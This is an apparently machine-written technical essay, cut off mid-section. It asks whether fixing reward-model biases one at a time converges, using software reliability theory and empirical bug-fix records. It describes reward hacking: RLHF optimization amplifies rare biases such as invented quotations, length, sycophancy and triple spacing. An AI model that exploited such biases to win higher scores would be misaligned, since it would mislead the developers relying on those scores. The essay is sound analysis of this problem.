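# Does fixing reward-model biases one at a time converge on a robust reward model?

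## Reward-model biases, the repair loop and what convergence would mean

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which stands in for a human's judgment of how good the response is. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to give answers that suit its readers. Human judgment is slow and expensive, while a reward model can score millions of responses. But reward models also make systematic errors, called biases, in which they score a response higher for a feature that does not make it better. Many favor answers that are long, sound confident or agree with the user.

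Developers usually repair reward-model biases one at a time. They notice a bias, patch it, add a test for it and move on to the next. Whether this process converges on a robust reward model depends on how training uses the scores and on what "converges" means.

### Training a reward model, and training against it

The raw data are comparisons. For a prompt $x$, a person (or another language model) looks at two responses and picks the better one. The usual way to turn picks into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests. The RLHF Book, an online textbook by Nathan Lambert, gives it in this form:

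$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$. A gap of 0 between two scores means even odds, a gap of 1 means the higher-scoring response wins about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, because only the gaps matter. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Training adjusts its weights to minimize $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, averaged over pairs of a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$.

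Nothing in this loss separates quality from features that correlate with it. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) report in *From Lists to Emojis* that preferred responses averaged 192 words, and the others 160, in votes from LMSYS Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. A model that gives some credit for length will predict such votes better than one that gives none. A small amount of data can be enough to teach a bias. When Zhang and colleagues mixed into a filtered dataset just 0.7% of pairs in which a response with a list beat the same response without one, the reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%.

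Developers then put the scores to work on a policy, the language model that they want to improve. In best-of-N selection the policy writes N responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score; the policy's weights stay as they were. In reinforcement learning the weights change, so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Left alone, this process would drift toward whatever scores highest, however odd, so the objective includes a charge for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before this stage:

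$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets the price of distance. This problem has an exact solution. The KL term is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ under $\pi$, so for each prompt the bracket rearranges to

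$$-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^\star\big) + \beta \log Z(x), \qquad \pi^\star(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions coincide. So the best policy is $\pi^\star$: the reference policy, reweighted by the exponential of the reward over $\beta$.

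For two responses whose scores differ by $b$, optimization multiplies the odds between them by $e^{b/\beta}$. Small biases matter because this factor grows exponentially with $b$. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with $\beta = 0.02$, at which an undeserved bonus of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 150. Real training runs stop well short of the optimum, but they push the odds in the same direction. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the preprint edition of the same textbook, Lambert (2025) explains that when optimization goes too far, the reward model's score usually keeps climbing while the quality of the responses peaks and then falls.

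### What counts as a bias

A preference for long answers is not automatically an error, since long answers often contain more. To isolate a single attribute, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, use counterfactual pairs: two responses to the same prompt that differ, as nearly as a rewriter can manage, only in whether they have attribute $A$. The reward model's bias strength is the mean score gain from adding the attribute,

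$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{i}\big[r(x, y^i_{A=1}) - r(x, y^i_{A=0})\big],$$

where $i$ runs over the pairs for a prompt. A separate judge compares the same pairs, and $J(A)$ is the share in which the judge prefers the version with the attribute, with ties counting as half. The attribute is a bias if $R(A) > 0$ and $J(A) < 0.5$.

In one of Wang and colleagues' pairs, the user asks whether a newspaper had published a correction to a poll. The original response says only that the assistant can't provide information about specific articles. The rewritten one adds an invented quotation, "That's false," from an invented editor-in-chief, "Jane Doe". An automated search of Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open-weight reward model, found this attribute. Wang and colleagues then wrote a broader attribute by hand, which covers specific, subtly false details about an event that never happened. Adding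 such details raised the score by 2.52 on average, but the judge preferred the embellished version only 16% of the time.

The definition misses any bias that the judge and the reward model share, and the judge in that study was itself a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Shared biases are plausible, since Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo picked the version with bold text in 89.5% of pairs that were otherwise identical. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) partly avoids this problem by comparing the reward model's choices with human judgments on 100 pairs per feature. The strict $J(A) < 0.5$ test also excludes any attribute about which the judge is exactly indifferent. Zhang and colleagues would count such an attribute, because their standard for an unbiased model is a 50% win rate on pairs that differ only in format.

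A reward model's biases also depend on the prompts it is tested on. Wang and colleagues found that Skywork-V2-8B favored only one of seven formatting features, bold text, on a broad mixture of 512 prompts. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it strongly favored lists as well.

Researchers most often report biases involving length, overconfidence, sycophancy (agreeing with the user) and formatting. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured five reward models, most of them near the state of the art. They found biases involving length, confidence and sycophancy, and sensitivity to the order of answers and to the writing style of particular language models.

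### The repair loop

Practice varies, but the enumerate-and-patch loop goes roughly like this:

1. Find a candidate bias, from users' complaints, from odd habits in a trained policy, or from a search of the reward model itself.
2. Confirm it. *RewardExplainer* (2026), for instance, keeps a candidate only if the reward model disagrees with a human preference and the proposed explanation passes a counterfactual test in both directions.
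3. Patch it.
4. Test again for the named bias, check that general accuracy has held up, and store the test for reuse.
5. Train a policy on the patched reward, and go back to the start when the next bias appears.

Developers can patch a bias at four points. The earliest is the preference data, where they add, remove or rebalance pairs so that the attribute no longer predicts which response wins, and then retrain the reward model.

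A repair can also target the reward model's internals. Fein and colleagues average the model's final-layer activations over texts with the attribute, subtract the average over texts without it, and scale the result to a unit vector $p$. They then replace each activation $h$ with $h - (p^\top h)\,p$ before the model computes its score. This deletes whatever the model encodes along that direction and needs no retraining.

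Further downstream, a developer can leave the reward model unchanged and correct its score, for example by fitting a curve of score against length and subtracting it. The last place to intervene is the training reward. Lamparth and colleagues subtract $\lambda$ times the number of tokens (word pieces) divided by 100, so with $\lambda = 4$ every extra hundred tokens lower the reward by four points. The main difference is that a score correction applies wherever the reward model is used, including best-of-N selection and data filtering, while a training penalty affects only one training run.

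Lamparth and colleagues argue that some repeated repair of this kind is unavoidable when no program can check the answer, because biases often surface only after training. They also warn that a patch may shift the pressure to another feature, which they call bias substitution, and that the next round then has to target the new bias.

### Four things "converges" could mean

In the most ambitious sense, convergence would mean that after enough rounds the list names every bias the reward model has. This makes sense only if biases can be counted, and they barely can. The invented quotation could be a bias of its own or a special case of a preference for invented detail. The search log of Wang and colleagues has separate entries for "extra spacing between words" and "triple spaces between words". A list could therefore be complete at one level of description and have many gaps at another.

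In a weaker sense, convergence could mean that new biases become rare. The discovery curve, which plots the number of distinct biases found against search effort, would then flatten. This definition is appealing largely because developers can measure it, but the curve depends on how they search as well as on the reward model. When Wang and colleagues artificially added known preferences to a reward model, the first stage of their search worked best for attributes that a good share of the sampled responses had and a good share lacked. Such a search can stop finding new biases while biases toward text that nobody sampled remain.

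Or the claim might be that each patch leaves the system no worse. Even if that were true, the system might never become robust, because a quantity that never falls and has a ceiling must level off but can do so far below the ceiling. The premise also may not hold. Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models, whose developers had curated the data to remove a bias toward verbosity, now sometimes prefer a concise wrong answer to a long correct one.

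What a developer needs before training a policy is a bound on harm. Write $q(x,y)$ for the true quality of a response. The harm that an optimizer extracts is the quality lost between the reference policy and the optimized one, and convergence in this sense means that the loss falls below a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and stays there:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[q] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}[q] \le \varepsilon$$

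The list never has to be complete, as long as the missing biases are too weak or too hard to reach to do much damage. The bound is meaningful only for a stated optimizer with a particular $\beta$ or $N$.

New biases can become rare to find while the remaining ones can still be exploited to do a lot of harm, as the triple-space bias shows. In one training batch, Wang and colleagues found that putting three spaces between words raised the reward-model score by an average of 0.41 on questions asking for the assistant's opinion about politics, though the judge preferred the spaced-out version only 3% of the time. None of the ordinary responses they sampled had such spacing. The search found this bias by luck, after a typo in one sampled response led to a series of guesses about typography.

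Suppose that the reference policy produces triple spacing once in a million responses (an assumed figure) and that the gain is 0.41 for every pair. An auditor who reads 10,000 fresh responses per round will wait about a hundred rounds, on average, to see one case, and the discovery curve will be flat until then. Optimizing with $\beta = 0.02$ multiplies the odds of triple spacing by $e^{0.41/0.02}$, or about 800 million, which raises them from one in a million to 800 to 1. At the optimum, 99.9% of responses have the defect.

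More generally, an attribute with reference probability $p$ and bonus $b$ appears in most responses once $b/\beta$ exceeds $\ln(1/p)$. The required bonus grows only logarithmically with rarity, so making the attribute a thousand times rarer raises that bonus by just $6.9\beta$. How much rarity protects depends heavily on the optimizer, though. With $\beta = 0.1$, the attribute in the example above reaches only about 6 responses in 100,000, and with best-of-16 selection it would appear among the candidates for at most 16 prompts per million.

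These figures are for the ideal optimum. A policy in training learns only from the responses it samples, so if it never samples triple spacing, no update will reinforce it. Wang and colleagues say of their own findings that some of the text the reward model overrates may be too far from the reference policy for training to reach, but that it is hard to predict which biases this applies to.

### Borrowing the vocabulary of software testing

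Software engineers have been finding and fixing defects one at a time for decades, and their terms carry over fairly well.

| Term | In a program | In a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | A defect in the code | A bias, such as a bonus for length |
| Failure | A run in which the defect shows | A comparison in which the worse response scores higher |
| Operational profile | How often each kind of input occurs in use | How often each kind of prompt and response reaches the scorer |
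| Regression suite | Stored tests for past faults, for rerunning after each change | Stored counterfactual pairs for past biases, for the same purpose |

Fixing reward-model biases differs from debugging a program in at least two ways. First, a programmer can often find the line that contains a fault and fix it without changing the others. A reward model's bias is spread across weights that also help the model score responses correctly, so retraining to remove it can change its scores on any input. Second, correctness is harder to define for a reward model. A program often has a specification, but a reward model is judged against human preferences. Zhang and colleagues found that human voters also favor bold text and lists, so a reward model that favors them has learned its data accurately.

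The analogy is weakest for the operational profile, the proportions in which users supply different inputs. An engineer can estimate how often a program will fail by testing it on inputs in those proportions, because ordinary users of a spreadsheet do not search for the formula that crashes it. (Attackers do, so software security is in some ways the closer comparison.) An optimizer inherently searches for faults, because the factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ puts extra weight on the responses that the reward model overrates.

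A reward model scores inputs from two distributions. The audit distribution is the fixed set of prompts and responses on which developers test the model, and a regression suite samples from it. The policy-induced distribution consists of the responses that the policy writes after optimization against the reward model. Every patch that alters the scores changes this second distribution, since a new reward produces a new policy. Engineers would want to track the failure rate on the policy-induced distribution, but they can't measure it before the fix because the new policy's responses don't exist yet.

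## Reliability theory: when finding and fixing faults converges

Since the early 1970s, software engineers have used statistical models, called reliability growth models, to describe how often a program fails as developers find and fix its faults. Under the usual assumptions, fixing faults one at a time converges, and simple calculus gives a bound on how slowly. But those assumptions include a fixed operational profile, meaning that the distribution of inputs stays the same. For a reward model, that distribution changes as soon as a policy trains against it.

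### Equal faults

Jelinski and Moranda published one of the first of these models in 1972. A program starts with $N$ faults, each of which causes failures at the same rate $\phi$, and developers fix a fault perfectly the first time it shows. Littlewood and Sofer, in *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model*, write the failure rate just before the $i$-th failure as

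$$\lambda_i = (N - i + 1)\,\phi$$

Every fix lowers the failure rate by $\phi$, and the $N$-th fix removes the last fault. Waiting times between failures follow exponential distributions, so the chance of a failure in the next minute doesn't depend on how long the program has run without one.

By time $t$ testers should have found $N(1-e^{-\phi t})$ faults on average. Goel and Okumoto's model of 1979 has the same discovery curve,

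$$M(t) = a\,(1 - e^{-\phi t}),$$

except that the number of faults is itself random, with mean $a$ (textbooks usually write $b$ for $\phi$). The curve climbs steeply and then flattens toward $a$. In both models progress is exponential: a tenfold cut in the failure rate always takes another $2.3/\phi$ of testing, however reliable the program already is.

Littlewood and Sofer fitted the Jelinski–Moranda model to several sets of failure records from real programs, and in almost every one it predicted better reliability than the program went on to show. For one system, from the 25th failure onward, the fitted $N$ equaled the number of faults already found, which implied that none remained, yet the program kept failing. The problem was partly statistical. The data come from early in debugging, and $N$ is estimated by extending a line fitted to those data until it reaches zero, so a small error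 in the slope changes the estimate a lot. A Bayesian version of the model predicted better on every data set they compared, but they also doubted the assumption that every fix brings the same improvement.

A developer who fits such a curve to a list of reward-model biases could make the same mistake and conclude that the list is nearly complete when only the easy-to-find biases have run out.

### Unequal faults and the long tail

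Littlewood (1981), in *Stochastic Reliability-Growth*, let faults have different rates. Frequent faults tend to show first, so early fixes do more good than later ones. In Miller (1985), in *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth*, the general version gives fault $i$ its own rate $\lambda_i$. The expected number of faults found by time $t$, and the rate at which new ones appear, are

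$$M(t) = \sum_i \big(1 - e^{-\lambda_i t}\big), \qquad m(t) = M'(t) = \sum_i \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i t}$$

Since developers fix every fault that has shown, $m(t)$ is also the expected failure rate of the program at time $t$.

In Littlewood's model the rates come from a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves with a shape $k$ and a scale $s$. The expected failure rate then works out to

$$m(t) = \frac{N k s}{(1 + s t)^{k+1}}$$

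This is a power law, which falls much more slowly than an exponential. When $k$ is close to zero, each tenfold cut in the failure rate takes about ten times as much total testing.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives an example from tests of a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew only 3.6 times. Miller cites more direct evidence from Nagel's experiments, which debugged the same program up to 50 separate times to estimate each fault's rate. From the most frequent fault to the least, each rate was roughly a fixed fraction of the one before. Adams's records from IBM also have a long tail of very rare faults.

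Miller also shows that failure data from a limited period cannot sharply distinguish a model with finitely many faults from one with infinitely many. A curve of reward-model biases found over time therefore can't establish whether the number of biases is finite.

### The worst case

Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, bound the remaining failure rate without knowing any of the individual rates. They assume that

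- removing one fault does not change the failure rates of the others,
- the inputs keep arriving in the same proportions, so the rates stay constant,
- developers detect and correct a fault as soon as it causes a failure.

A fault with rate $\lambda$ survives testing for a time $t$ with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$, so on average it contributes $\lambda e^{-\lambda t}$ to the failure rate afterward. This is small if $\lambda$ is large, because the fault has almost certainly shown already, and small if $\lambda$ is tiny, because the fault hardly ever matters. To find the worst case in between, set the derivative to zero:

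$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\lambda e^{-\lambda t} = (1-\lambda t)\,e^{-\lambda t} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{1}{t}$$

At this rate the contribution is $1/(et)$, where $e \approx 2.718$. No fault can do worse, so $N$ faults leave an expected failure rate of at most

$$m(t) \le \frac{N}{et}$$

Under these assumptions, finding and fixing a finite number of faults converges in the sense that matters for harm. The failure rate goes to zero at least as fast as $1/t$, even if most of the faults remain.

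In one controlled experiment on programs with 31 known faults, most times to failure stayed within the bound. The worst exception came from a faulty correction. Field data from telephone switches also fit the bound fairly well, though reliability sometimes dropped after long use, apparently when new sites with different usage came online. These checks are weaker than they look because Bishop and Bloomfield based $N$ on the faults already known, adding a margin of about 50% for the field data, whereas a developer making a real prediction would need $N$ in advance. Bishop and Bloomfield later derived a less pessimistic bound by assuming a log-normal distribution of failure rates, in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*.

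It is unclear what $N$ counts for a reward model. Software has the same problem. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) point out in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* that programmers identify a fault by the change that fixes it, and many different changes would work. They prefer to speak of a failure region, the set of failing inputs that some change fixes exactly. On this reading, $N$ for a reward model is the number of patches needed to remove all the biases.

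### A worked example

Suppose that a reward model has 1,110 biases. Ten of them show at a rate of 0.1 per audit batch, 100 at 0.001, and 1,000 at 0.00001. The starting failure rate is $1 + 0.1 + 0.01 = 1.11$ per batch. Developers patch each bias perfectly when it first shows. Miller's sums then give:

| Batches audited | Biases found | Failure rate left | Bound $N/(et)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.11 | – |
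| 10 | 7 | 0.48 | 40.8 |
| 100 | 21 | 0.10 | 4.08 |
| 1,000 | 83 | 0.047 | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 205 | 0.0091 | 0.041 |
| 100,000 | 742 | 0.0037 | 0.0041 |

After 100 batches, the developers have found fewer than 2% of the biases, but the failure rate has fallen by 91%. The ten frequent biases caused most of the failures, and they are almost certainly gone. The next 900 batches only halve the remaining failure rate.

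The bound is uninformative at 100 batches because it exceeds the starting rate. At 100,000 batches it is nearly exact, because the thousand rare biases all have the worst possible rate, $\lambda = 1/t$.

This is the best case for finding and fixing biases one at a time. If the reward model were used on the same distribution it was audited on, a developer could reasonably stop after a few hundred batches and leave a thousand biases in place.

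### Estimating the unseen part

Auditors of a real reward model don't know the rates in the example, but they can estimate the remaining failure rate from the audit log alone if they leave the model unpatched for a while and record repeat failures.

A bias with rate $\lambda$ shows exactly once in $t$ batches with probability $\lambda t\, e^{-\lambda t}$. Summing over all biases, the expected number seen exactly once is $t \cdot m(t)$. So if $f_1$ biases appear once in the log, $f_1/t$ estimates the failure rate due to all the biases that have not shown at all. The log contains $n$ failures in total, at an overall rate of $n/t$. Dividing one rate by the other gives

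$$P(\text{next failure exposes a new bias}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

This is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. In the example, 100 unpatched batches would produce about 111 failures, and about 10 biases would appear exactly once. The chance that the next failure exposes a new bias is therefore about 9%, although 98% of the biases are still unknown. The estimated rate of failures from unseen biases is $10/100 = 0.10$ per batch, which matches the table.

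(The formula also gives another way to read the worst-case bound. Since $\lambda t\,e^{-\lambda t}$ never exceeds $1/e$, at most 37% of the faults can be expected to have shown exactly once at any given time.)

I think this is a better stopping rule than watching the discovery curve flatten, because it estimates a failure rate instead of a count. The estimate depends on how auditors name biases. If they log one bias under two names, as with the spacing entries in Wang and colleagues' search log, it counts as two biases seen once each instead of one seen twice, and the estimate rises. The estimate also holds only for the distribution that produced the log.

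### Adding an optimizer

Now a policy trains against the patched reward model. To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat each batch in the example as a single response from the reference policy, so a rate of 0.001 means that a bias appears in 0.1% of reference responses. About 90 of the 100 biases in that group remain after the audit. We assume that one of them earns a bonus of 2.

With $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the biased feature by $e^{2/0.5} = e^4 \approx 55$, which raises its share of responses from 0.1% to about 5%. With $\beta = 0.25$, the share would be 75%. The reward model is the same as it was during the audit, and only the responses have changed.

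The effect on the total is worse. If all the leftover biases carried the same bonus, occurred independently, and had additive bonuses, the policy optimized at $\beta = 0.5$ would show about five of them per response on average, compared with 0.10 in the audit.

Bishop and Bloomfield's argument can be repaired to allow for this, at a price. A bias with bonus $b$ now contributes at most $e^{b/\beta}\,\lambda e^{-\lambda t}$, since $\lambda$ still governs whether the audit finds it but the optimizer multiplies how often it shows later. Under the same independence assumption, the bound becomes

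$$\frac{1}{et}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{b_i/\beta}$$

This still goes to zero as auditing continues, so in principle the process still converges. But with a bonus of 2, developers need 55 times as much auditing for the same guarantee when $\beta = 0.5$, and 485 million times as much when $\beta = 0.1$.

Reweighting the audit results helps only partly. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, by Bishop and Povyakalo, studies systems whose test profile differs from the profile in operation. For a reward model, the ideal weights are known up to a constant, because they are the factors $\exp(r/\beta)$ of the optimal policy. But a feature that never appeared in the audit sample adds nothing to a reweighted average, however large its weight would have been.

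The profile also changes with every patch. Bishop and Bloomfield consider programs with several modes of use. When a program enters an untested mode, its effective testing time drops to zero and the bound jumps back up. They argue that these jumps average out once usage has cycled through all the modes. A policy retrained after each patch doesn't cycle through modes this way, so nothing guarantees that earlier auditing will cover the responses it produces next.

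### Looking for faults or sampling from use

If the audit distribution differs from the distribution in use, developers have to decide where to look for faults. Frankl and colleagues compare two strategies. In operational testing, testers draw inputs at random from the operational profile and wait for failures. In debug testing, they pick inputs they think are likely to cause failures.

Say that failure region $i$ causes failures at rate $q_i$ in use, and that a single test hits it with probability $d_i$. After $T$ tests, with a perfect fix for each region hit, the expected probability of failure in use is

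$$\sum_i q_i\,(1-d_i)^T$$

For operational testing, $d_i = q_i$. With one failure region and equal numbers of tests, debug testing is better exactly when $d > q$. With several regions, which strategy is better depends on which ones the tests hit. If both strategies have the same total chance of hitting a failure per test, and all regions fail equally often in use, operational testing gives the lower expected failure rate. For a fixed total, there is no benefit to making a minor region easier to detect than a more serious one.

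So one testing strategy can find many more failures than another and still produce a less reliable program. In the extreme case, which Frankl and colleagues call the "debugger's nightmare", testers keep finding and fixing failures that have almost no effect in use.

One of their numerical examples has a serious failure region with $q = 0.01$ and five minor ones with $q = 0.001$ each. The testers have six tests to bring the failure probability down from 0.015 to 0.01 or less. A debug tester aims one test at each region, with a 50% chance of hitting each minor region and a 1% chance of hitting the serious one. Debug testing finds at least one failure 97% of the time, compared with 8.7% for operational testing, but it meets the target only 4.1% of the time, compared with 5.8%. The average failure probability after testing is slightly lower with debug testing (0.0124 against 0.0144), so the better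 method depends on whether the developer wants to meet the target or lower the average.

Which kind of testing works better also depends on the number of tests. In another example, debug tests often hit one serious failure region but almost never hit 19 minor ones. After 400 tests, debug testing gives a lower expected failure probability than operational testing, 0.00226 against 0.00250. After 10,000 tests, debug testing has stalled at 0.0019, while operational testing has reached 0.0007. A regression suite for length bias and sycophancy could stall in the same way, because rerunning it gives little information about biases it doesn't cover.

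For reward models, sampling from the optimized policy is the closest thing to operational testing, and it can be far more efficient than a fixed audit. The leftover bias from the last example appears in 0.1% of reference responses, but optimization raises that to 5%. A perfect judge will miss the bias about 90% of the time after reading 100 reference responses, but only about 0.5% of the time after reading 100 optimized ones. However, developers must train the policy before they can sample from it, and train it again after each patch.

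Targeted searches, like the one that led Wang and colleagues to triple spacing, are debug testing. They can find biases that ordinary sampling would almost never reveal, and Frankl and colleagues agree that for very rare failures, only debug testing offers some hope of further improvement. But it can't show how reliable the resulting reward model is, because it doesn't measure how often an optimized policy will exploit the biases that remain.

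### What a clean test can show

Suppose that the testing goes as well as it can, and nothing fails. Littlewood and Strigini ask how much confidence this justifies. They start from a tester who considers every failure rate $\lambda$ equally plausible. After a time $t_0$ without failures, Bayes' theorem turns this into the density $t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}$, and the probability of running for a further time $t$ without failure is

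$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\; t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

Setting $t = t_0$ gives one half, so however long a program has run without failing, this tester should give only even odds that it will run that long again. If we count responses instead of hours, a tester who has seen 10,000 clean responses should give even odds that the next 10,000 will all be clean, and only about a 1% chance that the next million will be.

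Littlewood and Strigini admit that such complete ignorance is rather unrealistic. A tester who starts out more confident can end up more confident, but the extra confidence comes mostly from the starting belief. In their example, a tester who concludes from 1,000 failure-free hours that a program has an even chance of lasting a million hours must have believed almost exactly that before the test began.

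This limit can matter for reward models as well as for aircraft and nuclear plants. Reward models don't usually need to be free of failures, but optimization can make rare failures much more common. Suppose a developer will tolerate a bias with a bonus of 2 in at most 1% of optimized responses. With $\beta = 0.5$, the bias must appear in less than about 0.02% of reference responses, and under the same starting assumptions, about 16,000 clean reference responses would give 95% confidence of that. With $\beta = 0.1$, it would take about 140 billion. Both figures also assume a judge who notices every failure, including kinds that nobody has named yet.

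Patching weakens the evidence further, because a failure-free record applies only to the version that was tested. Bishop and Bloomfield are fairly unconcerned about bad fixes. A fault introduced by a correction at time $t_c$ adds at most $1/(e(t-t_c))$ to the failure rate, which in the long run is hardly worse than the fault it replaced. Littlewood and Strigini are stricter, at least for safety-critical software. They argue that a bad fix can do unlimited damage, and they see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the new version for a long time without failures caused by it. I find the stricter view more convincing for an ongoing repair loop, since the latest patch has never been running for long. Five batches after a patch, the bound for a fault it introduced is 0.074 failures per batch, 20 times the bound for a fault that has been present for 100 batches.

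## Records from software: regression suites, faulty fixes and bug counts over time

Reliability theory does not specify some practical quantities, such as how unevenly faults cause failures, how often a fix goes wrong and how much a given search misses. Software organizations have kept records relevant to all of these, but most of the records count faults, and a fault count is only loosely related to reliability.

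### Uneven faults at IBM

Adams (1984), in *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products*, estimated how often each known fault in nine IBM products would cause a failure for a single customer. The faults fell into eight classes, ranging from about one failure every 19 months to about one every 5,000 years. In every product, roughly a third of the faults were in the 5,000-year class. The figures for one product are typical. The last column comes from dividing each class's share of the faults by its mean time to failure.

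| Mean time to failure (years) | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 34.2% | 0.7% |
| 1,580 | 28.8% | 1.7% |
| 500 | 17.8% | 3.4% |
| 158 | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| 50 | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| 15.8 | 2.1% | 12.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 23.0% |
| 1.58 | 0.7% | 42.5% |

Fewer than 2% of the faults cause about two thirds of the failures, while the rarest 63% cause 2.4%. The estimates pool reports from many installations, so they can include faults that a single machine would hit about once in 5,000 years. Among 10,000 customers, such a fault appears about twice a year.

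Adams argued against installing every available fix in advance, because most faults would never affect a given customer and any fix might introduce a new fault. This advice is sound for a reward model only if nobody optimizes against its scores, since under optimization a rare bias needs only a slightly larger bonus to become as frequent as a common one. Adams's rarest class is about 3,200 times rarer than the most frequent one, and an extra bonus of $\beta \ln 3{,}200$ closes that gap, which is 0.81 with $\beta = 0.1$ and only 0.16 with $\beta = 0.02$.

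### How often a fix is wrong

Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2011), in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, sampled fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system. Depending on the system, at least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes were wrong and affected users. Among fixes for concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of parallel processes, 39% were wrong. About 43% of the bad fixes led to crashes, hangs, corrupted data or security problems. Developers who had never worked on the files before wrote 27% of the bad fixes.

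These rates are lower bounds, because a bad fix that nobody has noticed counts as a good one. Rates from other records differ, partly because definitions of a bad fix differ. Purushothaman and Perry (2005), in *Toward Understanding the Rhetoric of Small Source Code Changes*, studied a telephone-switching system and found that nearly 40% of fault fixes led to another fault. A one-line change of any kind had less than a 4% chance of introducing a fault. Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, estimated that about 7% of security fixes in open-source projects only partly closed the vulnerability and about 5% broke something else.

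How much does this matter for convergence? Suppose a program starts with $N$ faults and each fix creates $\rho$ new ones on average. Developers then have to make

$$N(1 + \rho + \rho^2 + \dots) = \frac{N}{1-\rho}$$

fixes in total, provided that $\rho < 1$. At $\rho = 0.2$ they need 25% more fixes than there were faults at the start, and at $\rho = 0.4$ they need 67% more. So bad fixes at the recorded rates make the loop longer without stopping it. If $\rho$ reaches 1, the loop never ends.

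A reward model could plausibly reach that point, since retraining can change its scores on any input. The formula also treats all faults as equally bad, which Adams's data contradict. A patch that replaces a mild bias with a severe one has $\rho = 1$ but makes the reward model worse.

### What regression suites catch

Developers rely on regression suites to catch bad fixes before release. Google runs one of the largest. *Taming Google-Scale Continuous Testing* (Memon, Gao and colleagues, 2017) reports about 150 million test runs there on an average day. In one of the paper's datasets, code changes triggered 5.5 million different tests, and only 63,000 of them, a little over 1%, ever failed.

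A regression suite can be useful even when its tests rarely fail. A test that never fails may cover code that nobody breaks, and part of a suite's value is that developers correct mistakes before they submit them. But passing the suite is weak evidence that the code is free of faults that no test was written for. Boris Beizer, a writer on software testing, described a version of this problem as the pesticide paradox, in which each method of finding bugs leaves behind the bugs it cannot find.

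Test failures can have causes other than a fault in the program. Labuschagne, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2017), in *Measuring the Cost of Regression Testing in Practice*, studied 61 open-source Java projects, where 18% of suite runs failed. About 13% of those failures were flaky, meaning the same test could pass or fail on the same code. Of the rest, 74% came from a fault in the program and 26% from a test that was wrong or out of date.

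Stored tests for reward-model biases can go out of date in much the same way. A suite built to remove length bias might contain only pairs in which the shorter answer is better. An overcorrected reward model that now prefers terse answers, including wrong ones, would pass every test. The suite would also need pairs in which the longer answer is better.

Fixed faults sometimes come back, and regression suites help catch them. Maddie Stone of Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, describes one such fault in *An Autopsy on a Zombie In-the-Wild 0-day* (2022). Developers of WebKit, the engine inside Apple's Safari browser, fixed a memory flaw in 2013. A reorganization of the code in 2016 undid the fix, and the flaw stayed open until 2022, when Apple learned that attackers were using it. A stored test for the original flaw might have caught the mistake in 2016.

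However, most bugs in changing software are new. Zhu and Böhme (2021), in *Regression Greybox Fuzzing*, studied about 23,000 bugs found by OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that fuzzes open-source projects, which means running them on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Recent code changes had introduced 77% of the bugs. A project typically had two or three bug reports a day when it first joined the service, and later three or four a week. Reports continued because developers kept adding new bugs.

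A reward model that never changes doesn't gain new faults this way. But a developer who retrains it on fresh data, or moves to a new base model, faces the same problem as those software projects. The rate at which biases were found in the old version is then weak evidence about the new one.

### Vulnerabilities that run out slowly, and variants that return

OpenBSD is a favorable case for finding and fixing faults, since its developers are known for auditing their code for security. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) followed it through 15 versions over seven and a half years and traced each reported vulnerability to the version in which it first appeared. Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported in that time, 62% were already in the first version studied.

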